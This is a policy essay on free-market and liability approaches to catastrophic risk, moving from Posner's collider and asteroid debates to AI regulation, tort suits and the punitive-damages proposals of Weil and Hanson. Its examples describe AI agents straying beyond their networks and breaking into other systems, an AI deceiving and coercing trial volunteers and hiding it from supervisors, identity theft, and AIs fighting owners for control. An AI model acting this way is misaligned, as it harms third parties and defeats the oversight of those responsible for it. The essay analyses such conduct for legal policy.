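Posner's figures support keeping the collider open, although he proposed closing it, at least for a time. It had already been running for four years, and closing it would not recover the $600 million spent on building it. Each further year would bring $250 million in benefits, against $130 million in running costs and $60 million in expected loss, for a net gain of $60 million. His calculation is a weak argument against building the collider in the first place.

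### What free-market critics said about Posner

In *Posner's Catastrophes, and Ours* (Mises Daily, 2006), the libertarian reviewer J. H. Huebert replied that the state was the greatest danger to human life. He cited an estimate that governments had killed at least 170 million of their own people in the twentieth century, and feared that Posner's proposals would give them more power to do so. He pointed out that the US Department of Energy owned the collider. Private investors had little reason to build one, because the research had no obvious commercial use. Congress could therefore remove the risk by ending the funding, without creating a new regulator.

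Huebert realised that this would not settle every case. He asked what libertarians should say if Bill Gates built a collider with a 1-in-100-billion chance of destroying the Earth. He answered in a footnote that probably no one should ever be allowed to take such a risk, because nobody could confine the harm to people who had agreed to it.

This is a large concession. With 8 billion people alive, the risk amounts to less than a tenth of one expected death, and the builder would be attacking no one. Huebert was writing in the *Journal of Libertarian Studies*, which Murray Rothbard founded, yet he would forbid an act that Rothbard's overt-act test allows. The hypothetical also resembles frontier AI more closely than the real collider does, because most frontier AI developers are private companies that expect to profit.

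Ronald Bailey, in Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, objected that Posner had undercounted existing protection. For several dangers, Posner divided yearly spending by the size of the possible loss and treated the result as the yearly probability that would justify the spending. For example, the US spent $2 billion a year on defence against biological attack, and Posner estimated the loss from a plague that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion. By his method, the spending made sense only if the yearly risk was about 1 in 500,000. He thought the real risk was much higher, so he concluded that the government was spending too little.

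Bailey replied that intelligence agencies, armed forces, medical research and the internet also help to protect people from a plague. He guessed that counting them all would raise the implied risk to between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A risk of 1 in 1,000 is implausible, because it would require $1 trillion of protection a year, about twice the American defence budget at the time. But he was right that a country's defences include many things nobody bought for that purpose, which is Wildavsky's argument for resilience.

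The more basic fault Parson found is that the method ignores what the extra money would buy. If no precaution can reduce a danger, spending on precautions is wasteful, however bad the danger is. If a cheap precaution would remove the danger, there is no reason to spend more. A large expected loss is a reason to look for remedies, but it doesn't show that any particular remedy works.

Others distrusted the people who would do the calculating. Marginal Revolution's *The economics of catastrophe* (2004) quotes a reviewer who called Posner "addicted to the rule of experts" because he wanted a "science court" to review dangerous government research. Posner wanted outsiders involved because Brookhaven had chosen the four scientists who first assessed its collider, and he thought all of them had careers that could benefit from its success. A public panel might be less biased towards the laboratory,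 but its members could have political biases.

### Taxing people to stop an asteroid

Defending against asteroids raises a different question for libertarians because it requires taxes rather than bans. Posner reported that NASA was spending $3.9 million a year on cataloguing nearby objects. A British task force had estimated a 1-in-250,000 yearly chance of an impact that would kill 1.5 billion people. Valuing each life at $2 million, Posner calculated an average loss of $12 billion a year, about 3,000 times that budget.

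This conclusion depends much less on the exact odds than the one about the collider. Bailey heard Posner give odds of 1 in 50 million to 1 in 100 million in a talk about the book. Even at those odds, the average loss would be $30 million to $60 million a year, still many times the spending. Some of the extra money would also have an obvious use in paying for telescopes to find asteroids that nobody has tracked yet.

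Many free-market economists think the state should pay for asteroid deflection. Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok use it as an example of a public good in their textbook *Modern Principles of Economics*. It protects even those who haven't paid, so each person has a reason to let others pay, and voluntary contributions may fall short even if everyone wants the protection. A tax solves this problem by making everyone contribute.

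In *Asteroid defense and libertarianism* (2011), published on The Volokh Conspiracy, the legal scholar Sasha Volokh accepted that Congress had the constitutional power to tax people for asteroid defence, but doubted that it had the moral right. He held that taxation violates rights and that the state may tax only to prevent more serious violations, for instance by paying for police and courts. He argued that an asteroid, like lightning or a falling tree, doesn't violate anybody's rights.

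The economist Bryan Caplan had once raised the asteroid case with Volokh to show that Volokh's principle was absurd. Volokh answered that this kind of argument fails against "someone who's willing to be absurd", but he admitted that his conclusion made him uncomfortable and said he was open to persuasion.

Volokh allowed one exception. If news of the asteroid would lead to looting and other crimes, the state could tax people to prevent those crimes. His principle therefore has the odd result that a government could tax people to stop an asteroid if it expected them to riot, but not if it expected them to stay calm or kept the danger secret.

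His post drew a lot of ridicule. The economist Brad DeLong called it proof that American libertarians were insane, and a writer in Mises Daily replied that DeLong had misunderstood a nuanced position. In a mailing-list post, *META*, Anderson (2011) made the simpler point that libertarians who oppose a tax for asteroid defence still want the defence, just as people who oppose a public fire department still want fires put out.

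They then have to explain who would pay. Anderson suggested that private insurers would try to stop an asteroid to avoid paying claims. Sullivan (2011), in *libertarian (asteroid) defense*, asked who would buy insurance against the end of the world, and who would be left to pay or collect. Huebert expected charitable foundations to step in because everyone wants to survive. Tabarrok (2015), in *More on Asteroid Defense*, hoped that companies mining asteroids for profit would incidentally make them easier to deflect.

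Tabarrok had also designed a contract for funding public goods privately. An organiser collects pledges towards a target and, if they fall short, returns the money with a bonus, so people have less reason to wait for others to pay. This could plausibly fund a telescope, but relying on it to deflect an asteroid already on its way would be risky, because people would die if the fundraising failed.

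Huebert also worried that the state would keep any weapons it built for deflecting asteroids. Wiener added that a botched deflection might make the collision worse or split one asteroid into several. These are good reasons to be careful about how a government defends the planet, but they also apply to a private foundation's rockets.

Volokh's objection doesn't apply in the same way to dangerous experiments, because somebody chooses to impose the risk. A libertarian could reject the asteroid tax and still support a ban on the experiment, as Huebert did with the imaginary Gates collider. The same reasoning could apply to an AI developer.

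### Errors that people survive

Wildavsky's and Simon's arguments both assume that people can respond when something goes wrong. When a metal becomes scarce, its price rises and miners look for more. When a boiler explodes, engineers examine the pieces and build a better one. Neither process works if the first serious error kills everyone who could have learned from it.

The philosopher Robert Goodin had made this objection to nuclear power in *No Moral Nukes* (1980). He argued that trial and error is appropriate only when people have good reason to expect small errors, and can recognise and correct them quickly. A reactor might not meet these conditions, because a safeguard could fail on a huge scale or a slow leak could harm people for years before anyone noticed.

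Wildavsky's approach is strongest where small failures reveal how a large one might happen. In *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) denied that the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania refuted his views on risk. Part of the core melted, but the containment building held, and other operators could study what had gone wrong. A ban on reactors would have prevented the accident, but it would also have prevented operators from learning from it. However, they could learn from it only because it stopped short of a catastrophe.

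Posner used the example of a land mine to explain when surviving a risk is evidence of safety. Suppose someone thinks there is a one-in-1,000 chance that an object on the ground is a mine that will explode if he steps on it. If he steps on it and nothing happens, he can be much more confident that it's safe, because a working mine would have gone off. The collider's four years without a disaster were much weaker evidence, because even if the yearly risk was 1 in 10 million, the chance of getting through four years was more than 99.9999 per cent. Stone objects, correctly, that each safe year should lower the estimate a little, but the reduction is far too small to matter.

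A clean safety record can also mislead people about larger risks. If each run of an experiment has a one-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone, there is about a 37 per cent chance of running it 1,000 times without disaster. The experimenters might think their precautions were working when they had only been lucky. With an ordinary hazard, they would have learned otherwise from a few accidents.

People can sometimes learn about a fatal error without risking it themselves. *Review of speculative 'disaster scenarios' at RHIC* (1999) assessed the dangers of a particle collider using evidence from cosmic rays, particles from space that have been causing violent collisions for billions of years. It also cited the survival of the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it. These natural collisions provided far more trials than any laboratory could run. AI developers have no comparable record, so they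 have to learn from tests and smaller failures, such as the AI incidents of 2026. Those help only if they resemble the catastrophe closely enough to show how to prevent it.

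## The case that markets and existing law are enough

Some free-market writers think AI needs no regulator of its own, because companies will learn from small failures as boiler makers did. They argue that officials can't know in advance what harm AI will do or how to prevent it, while customers, investors and insurers punish companies that sell unsafe products. If a product does hurt somebody, they say, existing law lets the victim sue and the state prosecute. They also argue that wide access to AI helps people defend themselves against those who misuse it, so the law should punish misuse rather than restrict the models. Finally, they say regulation delays inventions that would save lives and make people richer.

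The courts carry most of the weight in this argument, because they have to deal with whatever the market fails to prevent.

### What officials can't know

The claim that officials know too little comes from Hayek's 1945 article *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. When a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without hearing about the mine. A planner who wanted the same result would have to find out what each factory could use instead.

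In the law review article *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson argues that legislators lack what Hayek called "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", especially in fast-moving fields such as AI. To write a good rule for medical chatbots, for example, they would have to know how nurses in different hospitals will use the chatbots, which mistakes the nurses will catch and what next year's models will do.

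Officials also find it hard to correct a rule once they have made it. Changing one takes so many procedures that American agencies, according to Dickinson, increasingly avoid formal rules and rely on informal guidance. A judge, by contrast, can adjust an old principle in the next case.

Opponents of regulation add that people have a poor record of predicting what technology will do. Dickinson describes a cycle of wonder, fear and legislation. The Catholic Church praised the printing press as a "divine art" before coming to see it as a threat, and later generations feared novels, comic books, radio and video games. Dickinson cites Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who argues in *Permissionless Innovation* that fear of hypothetical worst cases makes innovation less likely. Higgins (2026), in *Don’t Panic*, makes a similar point about jobs. A century and a half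 ago most people worked on farms, and modern farming eliminated most of that work without causing widespread unemployment.

In *Rules for Robots*, a paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, Broughel complains that many proposals for AI licences and agencies lack evidence about both the problem and the remedy. He calls this "Ready! Fire! Aim!" rule-making, a phrase he borrows from William Reilly, a former head of the Environmental Protection Agency.

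Past fears that didn't come true offer less reassurance about AI than they seem to. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution and overpopulation among the disasters that people wrongly expected to have ended civilisation by now, but grants that each prediction has its own reasoning and needs a separate assessment. People who feared comic books were worried about children's morals, so their mistake is poor evidence about a technology that might help someone build a biological weapon. The absence of a nuclear war also doesn't prove that the warnings were foolish, since governments spent decades trying to prevent one.

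Hayek's argument also applies less widely than people who use it sometimes assume. The price of tin carries information about a shortage because the shortage affects the people who buy and sell tin. But an AI company can't learn from any price how much several billion strangers would pay to avoid a pandemic. A few companies also hold the most important knowledge about frontier models in their test results and incident logs, rather than it being scattered among thousands of factories. A government could ask them to publish it without having to know how every hospital should use a chatbot. Hayek's argument is therefore a strong reason to avoid detailed rules about the uses of AI, but a much weaker reason to avoid a duty of disclosure.

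### What customers and investors punish

Broughel argues that companies often have strong reasons to fix the problems they cause, especially when their money or reputation is at stake. He calls this "regulation by markets" and considers it faster and more sensitive than government regulation. For example, a bank that discovers its AI assistant has been leaking account numbers can cancel its contract with the vendor the same day, and other banks will hear about it within days, while an agency might take a year to write a rule against such leaks.

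As evidence, he cites steps AI companies had already taken when he wrote in 2023. Microsoft had an office for responsible AI, Google had published a security framework, and OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to a project on keeping advanced AI under control. But OpenAI dissolved the team behind that project in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. A company can abandon a voluntary promise whenever its priorities change, though customers and staff may punish it for doing so.

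Markets discipline companies much better for harm to their customers than for harm to third parties (externalities). Suppose a safeguard would cost an AI company $50 million and prevent $20 million of expected harm to its customers and $200 million of expected harm to third parties. The safeguard is well worth having, but selfish customers would pay at most $20 million extra for it, so a company that installed it would lose at least $30 million.

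Investors and insurers don't close this gap by themselves. An insurer charges a careless company more only for losses it might have to cover, and an investor worries about injuries to strangers only when they could reduce the company's profits. Both depend on somebody making the company pay for the harm it does to outsiders, which this camp believes the courts already do.

### An AI accident in court

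The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argues that many laws already apply to AI, because most laws address a kind of harm, whatever tool causes it. When American brokers began using AI, their regulator sent them a notice that created no new duties but reminded them that the old ones still applied. Judges likewise needed no AI statute to sanction lawyers who filed briefs citing cases that a chatbot had invented.

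The most important part of this general law is *tort law*, which lets injured people sue those who wronged them. Judge Glock of the Manhattan Institute (Judge is his first name) wants to rely on it instead of a new regulator. In Townhall's *Here’s What a Conservative Approach to AI Regulation Could Look Like* (2026), he argues that an AI company that brought down a power plant should have to pay for the harm, just as a company whose truck hits someone has to pay for the medical bills and lost work.

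In a hypothetical case, a shipping firm uses an AI agent, a system that carries out computer tasks by itself, to look for weaknesses in the firm's own network. The agent goes outside that network, gets into the computers of a nearby cold-storage warehouse and switches off the refrigeration, spoiling $400,000 worth of vaccines. The warehouse owner sues the agent's developer for negligence, which requires her to prove four things.

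She must first show that the developer owed her a duty of care, even though she never bought anything from it. This is probably the easiest part of her case, because people who create a risk of physical damage generally owe reasonable care to anyone they might foreseeably harm, and the developer could foresee that a hacking tool might reach the wrong computers.

Next she must show that the developer breached its duty. According to DT Next's *Product liability*, a reprinted newspaper editorial, companies are generally liable if they knew or should have known that their product was dangerous. Courts also ask what precautions a careful company would have taken. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose. A defendant is negligent if it failed to take a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than the probability of the accident,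 *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*. If a $10,000 barrier would have kept the agent inside the network, and there was a 5 per cent chance of a $400,000 accident without it, then *P* × *L* is $20,000 and the developer should have paid for the barrier.

Nobody will know that probability so exactly. The two sides will call experts to argue about the testing, monitoring and safeguards that other developers use, and the jury will have to decide which experts to believe.

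The owner must then prove causation, which means showing that the agent switched off the refrigeration and wouldn't have done so if the developer had taken proper care. Ballard Spahr's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* reports an interview with Mark Geistfeld, a law professor who leads an American Law Institute project on AI liability. One problem discussed in the interview is that even developers may not fully understand why a system produced a particular output. Geistfeld compared this with lawsuits over drugs and toxic chemicals, where courts already have to decide what probably caused an injury.

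Even identifying who caused the harm may take time. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Agents also pass work to other agents. Jordi Weinstock, a lecturer at Harvard Law School, says in Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* that one task might be spread across thousands of them, so that no human could easily reconstruct who did what.

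Finally, the owner must show damage that the law recognises, such as the spoiled vaccines. A clinic that lost a week's income because its vaccines never arrived would probably get nothing from the developer, since American courts usually refuse to compensate strangers for purely financial losses.

If she wins, the court may divide the damages between the developer and the shipping firm, depending on who should have set up the barrier. She could also sue under product liability, arguing that the agent's design was defective and that a safer one was feasible. But courts haven't settled whether an AI system is a product or a service, and they treat information differently from machinery.

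*How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, by the American free-speech organisation FIRE, illustrates this with the case of two people who picked mushrooms in 1988 using an encyclopedia that wrongly described them as safe. Both needed liver transplants, and they sued the publisher. A federal appeals court rejected their claim because it feared that such liability would discourage people from sharing ideas. FIRE worries that broad liability for chatbots would lead developers to block useful answers about leaky roofs or cleaning chemicals. The warehouse owner has a better chance than the mushroom pickers, because the agent acted on her refrigerators rather than just giving advice. FIRE accepts that the two cases may call for different treatment.

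Other laws might help her too. Consumer-protection officials could pursue the developer for deception if it had advertised that its agent could never leave a customer's network. Fraud would require proof that the developer knew the claim was false. A hacking charge would be harder to bring, because the main federal statute punishes intentional access and no human intended this break-in. Prosecutors would have a much easier case against a customer who had ordered the agent to attack the warehouse.

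Dickinson considers this kind of adaptation a strength of general law. He cites Epstein's remark that even Roman contract law would work today with "a little refurbishing at the edges". FIRE reports one tracker's count of nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers already in American courts. The DT Next editorial notes that lawsuits made the producers of cars, aeroplanes, tobacco and opioids change their products or restrict access to them. The writers want people to start suing AI companies but call liability an incomplete answer. It can also be slow, since smokers and their families lost in court for decades before the tobacco industry paid much.

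The Cato Institute admits that general law can also be too strict. An agency might stretch an old rule to cover a harmless new use, and rules written for human drivers may keep driverless cars off the road. Cato suggests *regulatory sandboxes*, in which officials suspend certain rules for a limited time and observe the results.

### When nobody can pay or sue

All of this works tolerably well in a case like the $400,000 of vaccines, but badly for near misses, because courts compensate people for losses and a near miss may cause hardly any. Glock said that without actual damages, there was no tort case over the Hugging Face break-in. He may be overstating this, because American computer-crime law lets some hacking victims claim the cost of investigating an intrusion, but those costs would be trivial for OpenAI. A tort court mostly has to wait for an accident, whereas an aviation regulator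 can ground a type of aircraft after a near collision.

At the other extreme, a loss can be too large for a company to pay. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a one-in-1,000 risk each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion a year. But the company can lose no more than the $500 billion it has, so its expected payout is at most $500 million a year. If the disaster would leave no one alive to sue, the expected payout is zero. At most, then, the threat of a lawsuit gives the company a reason to spend $500 million a year on prevention, a twentieth of the expected harm. Lawyers call such a company *judgment-proof* because it could not pay the damages a court would award, and so the law deters it too little.

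With some AI systems, it isn't obvious whom to sue, even for smaller losses. Anyone can download an *open model* and run it on their own machines, and thousands of people may copy and modify it. Weinstock and his colleagues compare the less dangerous of these systems to wild foxes, which people in medieval England tolerated although nobody controlled them. Nobody controlled wolves either, but people set out to eliminate them because they were dangerous.

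Defenders of existing law can partly answer this by arguing that the safeguards a company buys to avoid ordinary lawsuits may also prevent catastrophes. A developer that confines its agents to avoid paying for spoiled vaccines also makes it harder for them to shut down a national power grid. The company's managers also have personal reasons to be careful, since a catastrophe could kill them and some kinds of recklessness could send them to prison.

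How well lawsuits over small failures help prevent large ones depends on whether both have the same causes. AI agents that stray out of a network probably cause many small accidents before a huge one, so ordinary lawsuits should do some good. A model that can help design a virus might produce no lawsuits until somebody releases the virus. In that case the developer would have learned nothing from the courts beforehand, and the first claim would be for more than it could ever pay.

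### Spreading the defences

In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, Kristian Stout (2026) of the International Center for Law & Economics accepts that AI is risky, as electricity, aviation and teenage drivers are, but argues that policymakers should identify exactly where the risk arises. He thinks that in most of the frightening scenarios it comes from particular capabilities and who can use them, so regulating entire models burdens millions of harmless users to reach a few dangerous ones.

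Stout suggests something like the "know your customer" rules that require banks to check who is opening an account. For example, anyone could ask a biology model how vaccines work, but the provider might check a user's identity and laboratory before letting her design viruses. Providers could also watch for suspicious activity, such as a new customer scanning thousands of hospital computers overnight. He says only that such checks are worth considering, since they raise concerns of their own. Many libertarians already dislike the banking rules because they make banks collect information about customers for the state.

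Stout combines this with clear rules against specific misuse and with wide access to defensive AI. An AI that can help an attacker find a flaw in a hospital's software can also help the hospital find it first. He expects good security to come from many firms and individuals running their own defences, and he fears that licensing a few private bodies to inspect AI systems would slow this down. Some politicians share part of this view. Andrew Garbarino, a Republican congressman, told MeriTalk for its article *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* that defenders must be able to use advanced AI to fix vulnerabilities before adversaries exploit them.

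This is the camp's best reply on cyberattacks, but even there defenders have the harder job. A hospital may need weeks to update 500 machines without interrupting treatment, while an attacker needs only one machine that the hospital has missed. Defenders are at a greater disadvantage in biology. AI might propose a vaccine within days of an outbreak, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to billions of people, while the virus spread without any human effort.

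Stout's proposal also assumes the danger comes from a customer. Nobody outside OpenAI directed its agents to attack Hugging Face, so an identity check would have approved the user. A provider also can't restrict a dangerous capability until it knows the model has it. Someone must test each new model before release, which is much of what supporters of narrow regulation want the law to require. Stout could answer that providers will test without being told to, but then his proposal depends on the market incentives that fail to protect strangers.

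### The price of delay

Frazier (2025), in *Following Trump Executive Order on AI, Congress Must Act*, argues that developers need to release models to learn how to make them safer. He also warns about the harm of getting a technology late. Rural Americans waited decades longer than city dwellers for electricity, and he blames such uneven access for wide differences in economic opportunity and lifespan. Huddleston (2026), in the Cato article *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*, likewise argues that people have found ways to balance the risks without shutting down innovation.

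The harm from delay is easy to underrate because no one can identify the people it kills. Suppose driverless cars would eventually prevent 20,000 road deaths a year. If regulators held them back for one year, about 20,000 people would die who might have lived, but their families wouldn't know to blame the delay and so wouldn't go to court. A regulator who approved a car that killed 20 people would face prolonged press coverage.

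Opponents of AI regulation are right to count these deaths, but they can't assume that every AI rule would cause them. A safety rule for the most capable general-purpose models wouldn't apply to driverless cars. To use this argument against such a rule, opponents have to identify benefits that only the newest models can provide and estimate how long the rule would delay those benefits.

They also have to compare the loss with whatever the delay might prevent. If a year's delay caused 20,000 deaths but cut the chance of an engineered pandemic that would kill 20 million people by one in 1,000, the expected numbers of deaths caused and prevented would be equal. On a simple count of lives, anyone who expected a larger reduction in risk should favor the delay. If nobody used the delay to improve safety, it would cause the 20,000 deaths without reducing the risk.

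Broughel warns against "Pascal's mugging", the mistake of letting a tiny chance of an enormous loss override everything else. Frazier similarly wants Congress to stop states from enforcing laws that treat the smallest possibility of existential disaster as a reason for extreme precaution. This is a good objection to some arguments for regulation, but a risk of one in 1,000 isn't tiny by engineering standards, and few people would board an aeroplane with that chance of crashing.

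Frazier thinks a society should experiment by tolerating errors that are "small and diverse" and learning from them. Supporters of regulation could agree and still want a law against errors that are neither small nor diverse.

### What this camp would still accept

Few of these writers reject every new rule. Dickinson wants legal change in response to technology to be "rare, modest, and general". Frazier (2026), in *The AI Future*, calls for pilot programmes, compulsory reviews and laws that expire unless legislators renew them, so that politicians can admit a mistake and try something else. Broughel accepts regulation where current law is inadequate and the market has failed substantially. He adds that existential risks will probably need special, more aggressive treatment if someone shows them to be large enough. Someone who thinks the evidence already shows that they are could accept his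 whole framework and favour regulating frontier AI.

The question became more urgent when Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026. MeriTalk reports that some Democrats want a pause on advanced AI development or an agency with powers like the Food and Drug Administration's. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, has proposed new liability for AI developers. Even the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would override some state rules for developers, would leave generally applicable law in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

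Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, gave Cato's advice ten days after the vote. Londono saw a chance for a light law that deals with the main concerns, since President Trump could veto anything heavy-handed. He would accept a narrow safety law for frontier AI if it set a clear threshold for what counts as a catastrophe and required a judge to review the case before the government shut anything down. Both conditions reflect his distrust of executive discretion. The threshold would let a company tell in advance whether the law applies to it, and the review would prevent an official from closing it on a hunch.

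Such a law would go beyond the position that markets and existing law are enough, because it would let the state act before anyone had suffered a loss. It would also need to work quickly. Judges can issue emergency orders within hours, but only after someone has noticed the danger and brought them the evidence. In July, OpenAI took nearly a week to recognise its own agents.

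## The case for heavier liability instead of regulation

Some people who distrust regulators also think existing law is too weak. They accept that a company has too little reason to prevent a catastrophe whose damages it could never pay, and that courts would make it pay almost nothing for a near miss. They want the state to make developers pay for the danger they create but let them decide how to reduce it.

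The most detailed plan comes from Gabriel Weil, an American law professor. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a simpler formula for damages. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, has suggested paying everyone on Earth in advance.

### Putting a price on danger

In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an episode of the AXRP podcast, Weil imagined a company considering a bet with a 50 per cent chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The company's expected gain is $50 billion, and it can't lose more than it has, so it would probably take the bet. But if 8 billion people are alive and each life is worth $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use, the expected loss to everyone else is $80 billion. A company that had to pay that much would refuse the bet or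 look for a cheaper way to reduce the risk.

A tax could also make companies pay for the harm they do to outsiders. Weil used to campaign for a carbon tax, but he doubts that a tax would work for AI. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, whereas two AI models of the same size may differ greatly in how dangerous they are. A tax on size would charge a careful developer as much as a careless one. AI accidents are also easier to trace to a particular company than climate damage is, so lawsuits are more practical for AI.

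He prefers liability to safety rules for a reason close to Hayek's. Officials who write a rule have to know which precautions work, and at present even the leading developers don't know how to make very capable systems reliably safe. A developer that expected to pay for the risk would have to work this out for itself. It might, for instance, wait six months for better tools, even if no official had thought of requiring that.

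Weil wants strict liability because he thinks negligence law is too narrow. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court considers whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether the driver should have bought a smaller car. Weil expects courts likewise to check whether an AI developer followed standard safety practices, but not whether it should have built the system at all. A victim also has to name a precaution that would have prevented the injury, which may be impossible if nobody knows of one.

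American courts already apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities. In the Noema article *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Weil compares frontier AI development with keeping wild animals and blasting with dynamite. He thinks judges have the power to extend strict liability to frontier AI development but probably won't do so unprompted.

A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design takes a more limited approach. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil 2025) gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent steals people's identities and conceals the theft. Under the bill, the victims would have to show that a human who did the same would have committed a tort, and that neither the user nor any firm that had modified the model intended the theft or could have foreseen it. The developer would then have to pay, even if nobody could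 identify a precaution it had neglected.

### Damages for what nearly happened

Strict liability doesn't help much when the damage exceeds the company's wealth or when no court survives. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* therefore proposes punitive damages, a sum added to the compensation for a victim's losses. Courts would award them when an AI system did limited harm in a way that suggested it could easily have caused a catastrophe.

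The main example in Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion on average. The expected loss was $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages.

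*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, which Weil wrote to recruit help with the measurements, gives the general formula:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

*S* is the punitive damages for one plaintiff. *N* is the expected harm from disasters too large for anyone to compensate, judged by what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or deployed the system. *CP* is the plaintiff's own loss, and *CT* is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct.

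*EP* measures how closely the plaintiff's kind of injury is connected with the catastrophe. If precautions that halved the chance of her injury would also halve the risk of catastrophe, *EP* is 1. If they would cut that risk by only 10 per cent, it is 0.2. *EA* is the average *EP* across all compensable harms. A participant deceived by the system might therefore receive five times as much as one who lost the same amount through a simple dosing error, because deception is more closely connected with catastrophe.

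Weil's clinical-trial figures give the right incentive only if the developer was certain that the trial would go wrong. If the chance was 10 per cent, the developer would pay the $2 billion one time in ten, so its expected payment would be $200 million, a tenth of the danger it created. Applied strictly, the formula corrects for this, because the expected compensable harm, *CT*, would be $1 million rather than $10 million, and the total award would rise to $20 billion. But Weil also suggests estimating *CT* from the harm the system has done, which would leave the award too low whenever a near miss was unlikely.

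His plan would matter in cases like the break-in at Hugging Face, where the victim's losses were small. A jury could add a large sum to the damages if it found that OpenAI's agents had come close to causing a catastrophe, and nothing otherwise.

Current law makes this difficult. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to make them a high multiple of the compensation. In the clinical trial the multiple is 200. Economically minded legal scholars have argued for decades that the recklessness requirement makes little sense, but they have not persuaded the courts. Weil therefore puts more hope in legislation. It could also announce the rules before the first accident, but people who choose liability because they distrust politicians would have to rely on them to enact it.

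### Hanson's formula

Hanson is less worried than many people about an imminent AI disaster, but he wanted a policy that would help a lot if the danger is large and cost little if it is small. *Foom Liability* proposes one for *foom*, a scenario in which an AI system improves itself so quickly that it escapes its owners' control before they notice anything wrong. Foom requires many unusual things to happen together, so Hanson expects many partial failures for every complete one. If developers had to pay heavily for the partial failures, they would also work harder to avoid the complete one.

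His formula for the damages is:

D = (M + H) × F^N

*D* is the amount owed and *H* is the harm to the victims. *M* is a positive sum added in every case, so that an alarming failure is expensive even if it hurt people only slightly. *F* is a number greater than 1, and *N* is how many of these eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- the system was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
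- it deceived people intentionally
- its owners monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole property from people other than its owners

Hanson leaves the values of *M* and *F* open to debate. In the hypothetical warehouse case, an AI agent spoiled $400,000 of vaccines. If *M* were, for example, $600,000 and *F* were 10, and the court found two of the conditions, agency and negligent monitoring, the developer would owe ($400,000 + $600,000) × 10², or $100 million. Also finding deception would raise this to $1 billion, and finding all eight conditions would raise it to $100 trillion.

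In a discussion of *Foom Liability* on the internet forum LessWrong, Hanson defined a near miss as any case where at least one condition is present and someone causes, through an AI, a hurt they had a duty to avoid. This definition is so broad that it could cover an AI office assistant deleting a customer's files, just because the assistant acted as an agent. With the same illustrative values of *M* and *F*, its owner would owe at least $6 million, however little the files were worth.

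The formula's appeal is that a jury wouldn't have to estimate the chance of human extinction. Hanson wanted to limit the discretion of judges and juries, but Weil told AXRP that the formula wouldn't limit it by much. Most of the conditions are matters of degree, and there is no obvious reason to weight them equally. A court would also have to decide whether the owners' monitoring was negligent, although Hanson otherwise wants strict liability because proper care is so hard to judge. Still, a legislature could write a better formula into law if someone found one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless governments stop it, said he could see Hanson's rule helping if it applied worldwide.

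### What a one-in-a-million risk would cost

Both proposals depend on near misses. The clearest example is Weil's bet, where a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone came to an expected loss of $80 billion. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real risk. Damages of $80 billion would give a developer the right incentive if it were certain to face one near-miss case, but they would have to be $8 trillion if the chance of such a case reaching court were only 1 per cent.

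No developer could pay that. The table shows how much of the $80 billion a company worth $500 billion would take into account.

| Chance that a near miss reaches court | Punitive damages needed | Most the company can expect to pay | Share of the $80 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $80 billion | $80 billion | 100% |
| 16% | $500 billion | $80 billion | 100% |
| 10% | $800 billion | $50 billion | 63% |
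| 1% | $8 trillion | $5 billion | 6% |
| 0.1% | $80 trillion | $500 million | 0.6% |

A company's expected payment cannot exceed its wealth multiplied by the chance of a near-miss case. Even if a near miss were certain, a start-up worth $5 billion would take only 6 per cent of the danger into account. Near-miss damages, which were meant to solve the problem of companies that can't pay for a catastrophe, work only when near misses are common enough to keep each award affordable.

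Weil told AXRP that he doesn't know how often dangerous systems would reveal themselves through near misses before causing a disaster. A system might do so if its goals didn't extend beyond its immediate task, or if it tried to seize control too early and failed. He accepts that other policies will have to deal with any kinds of disaster that come without near misses. He adds that the law can work even if no near misses happen, as long as developers think they are likely.

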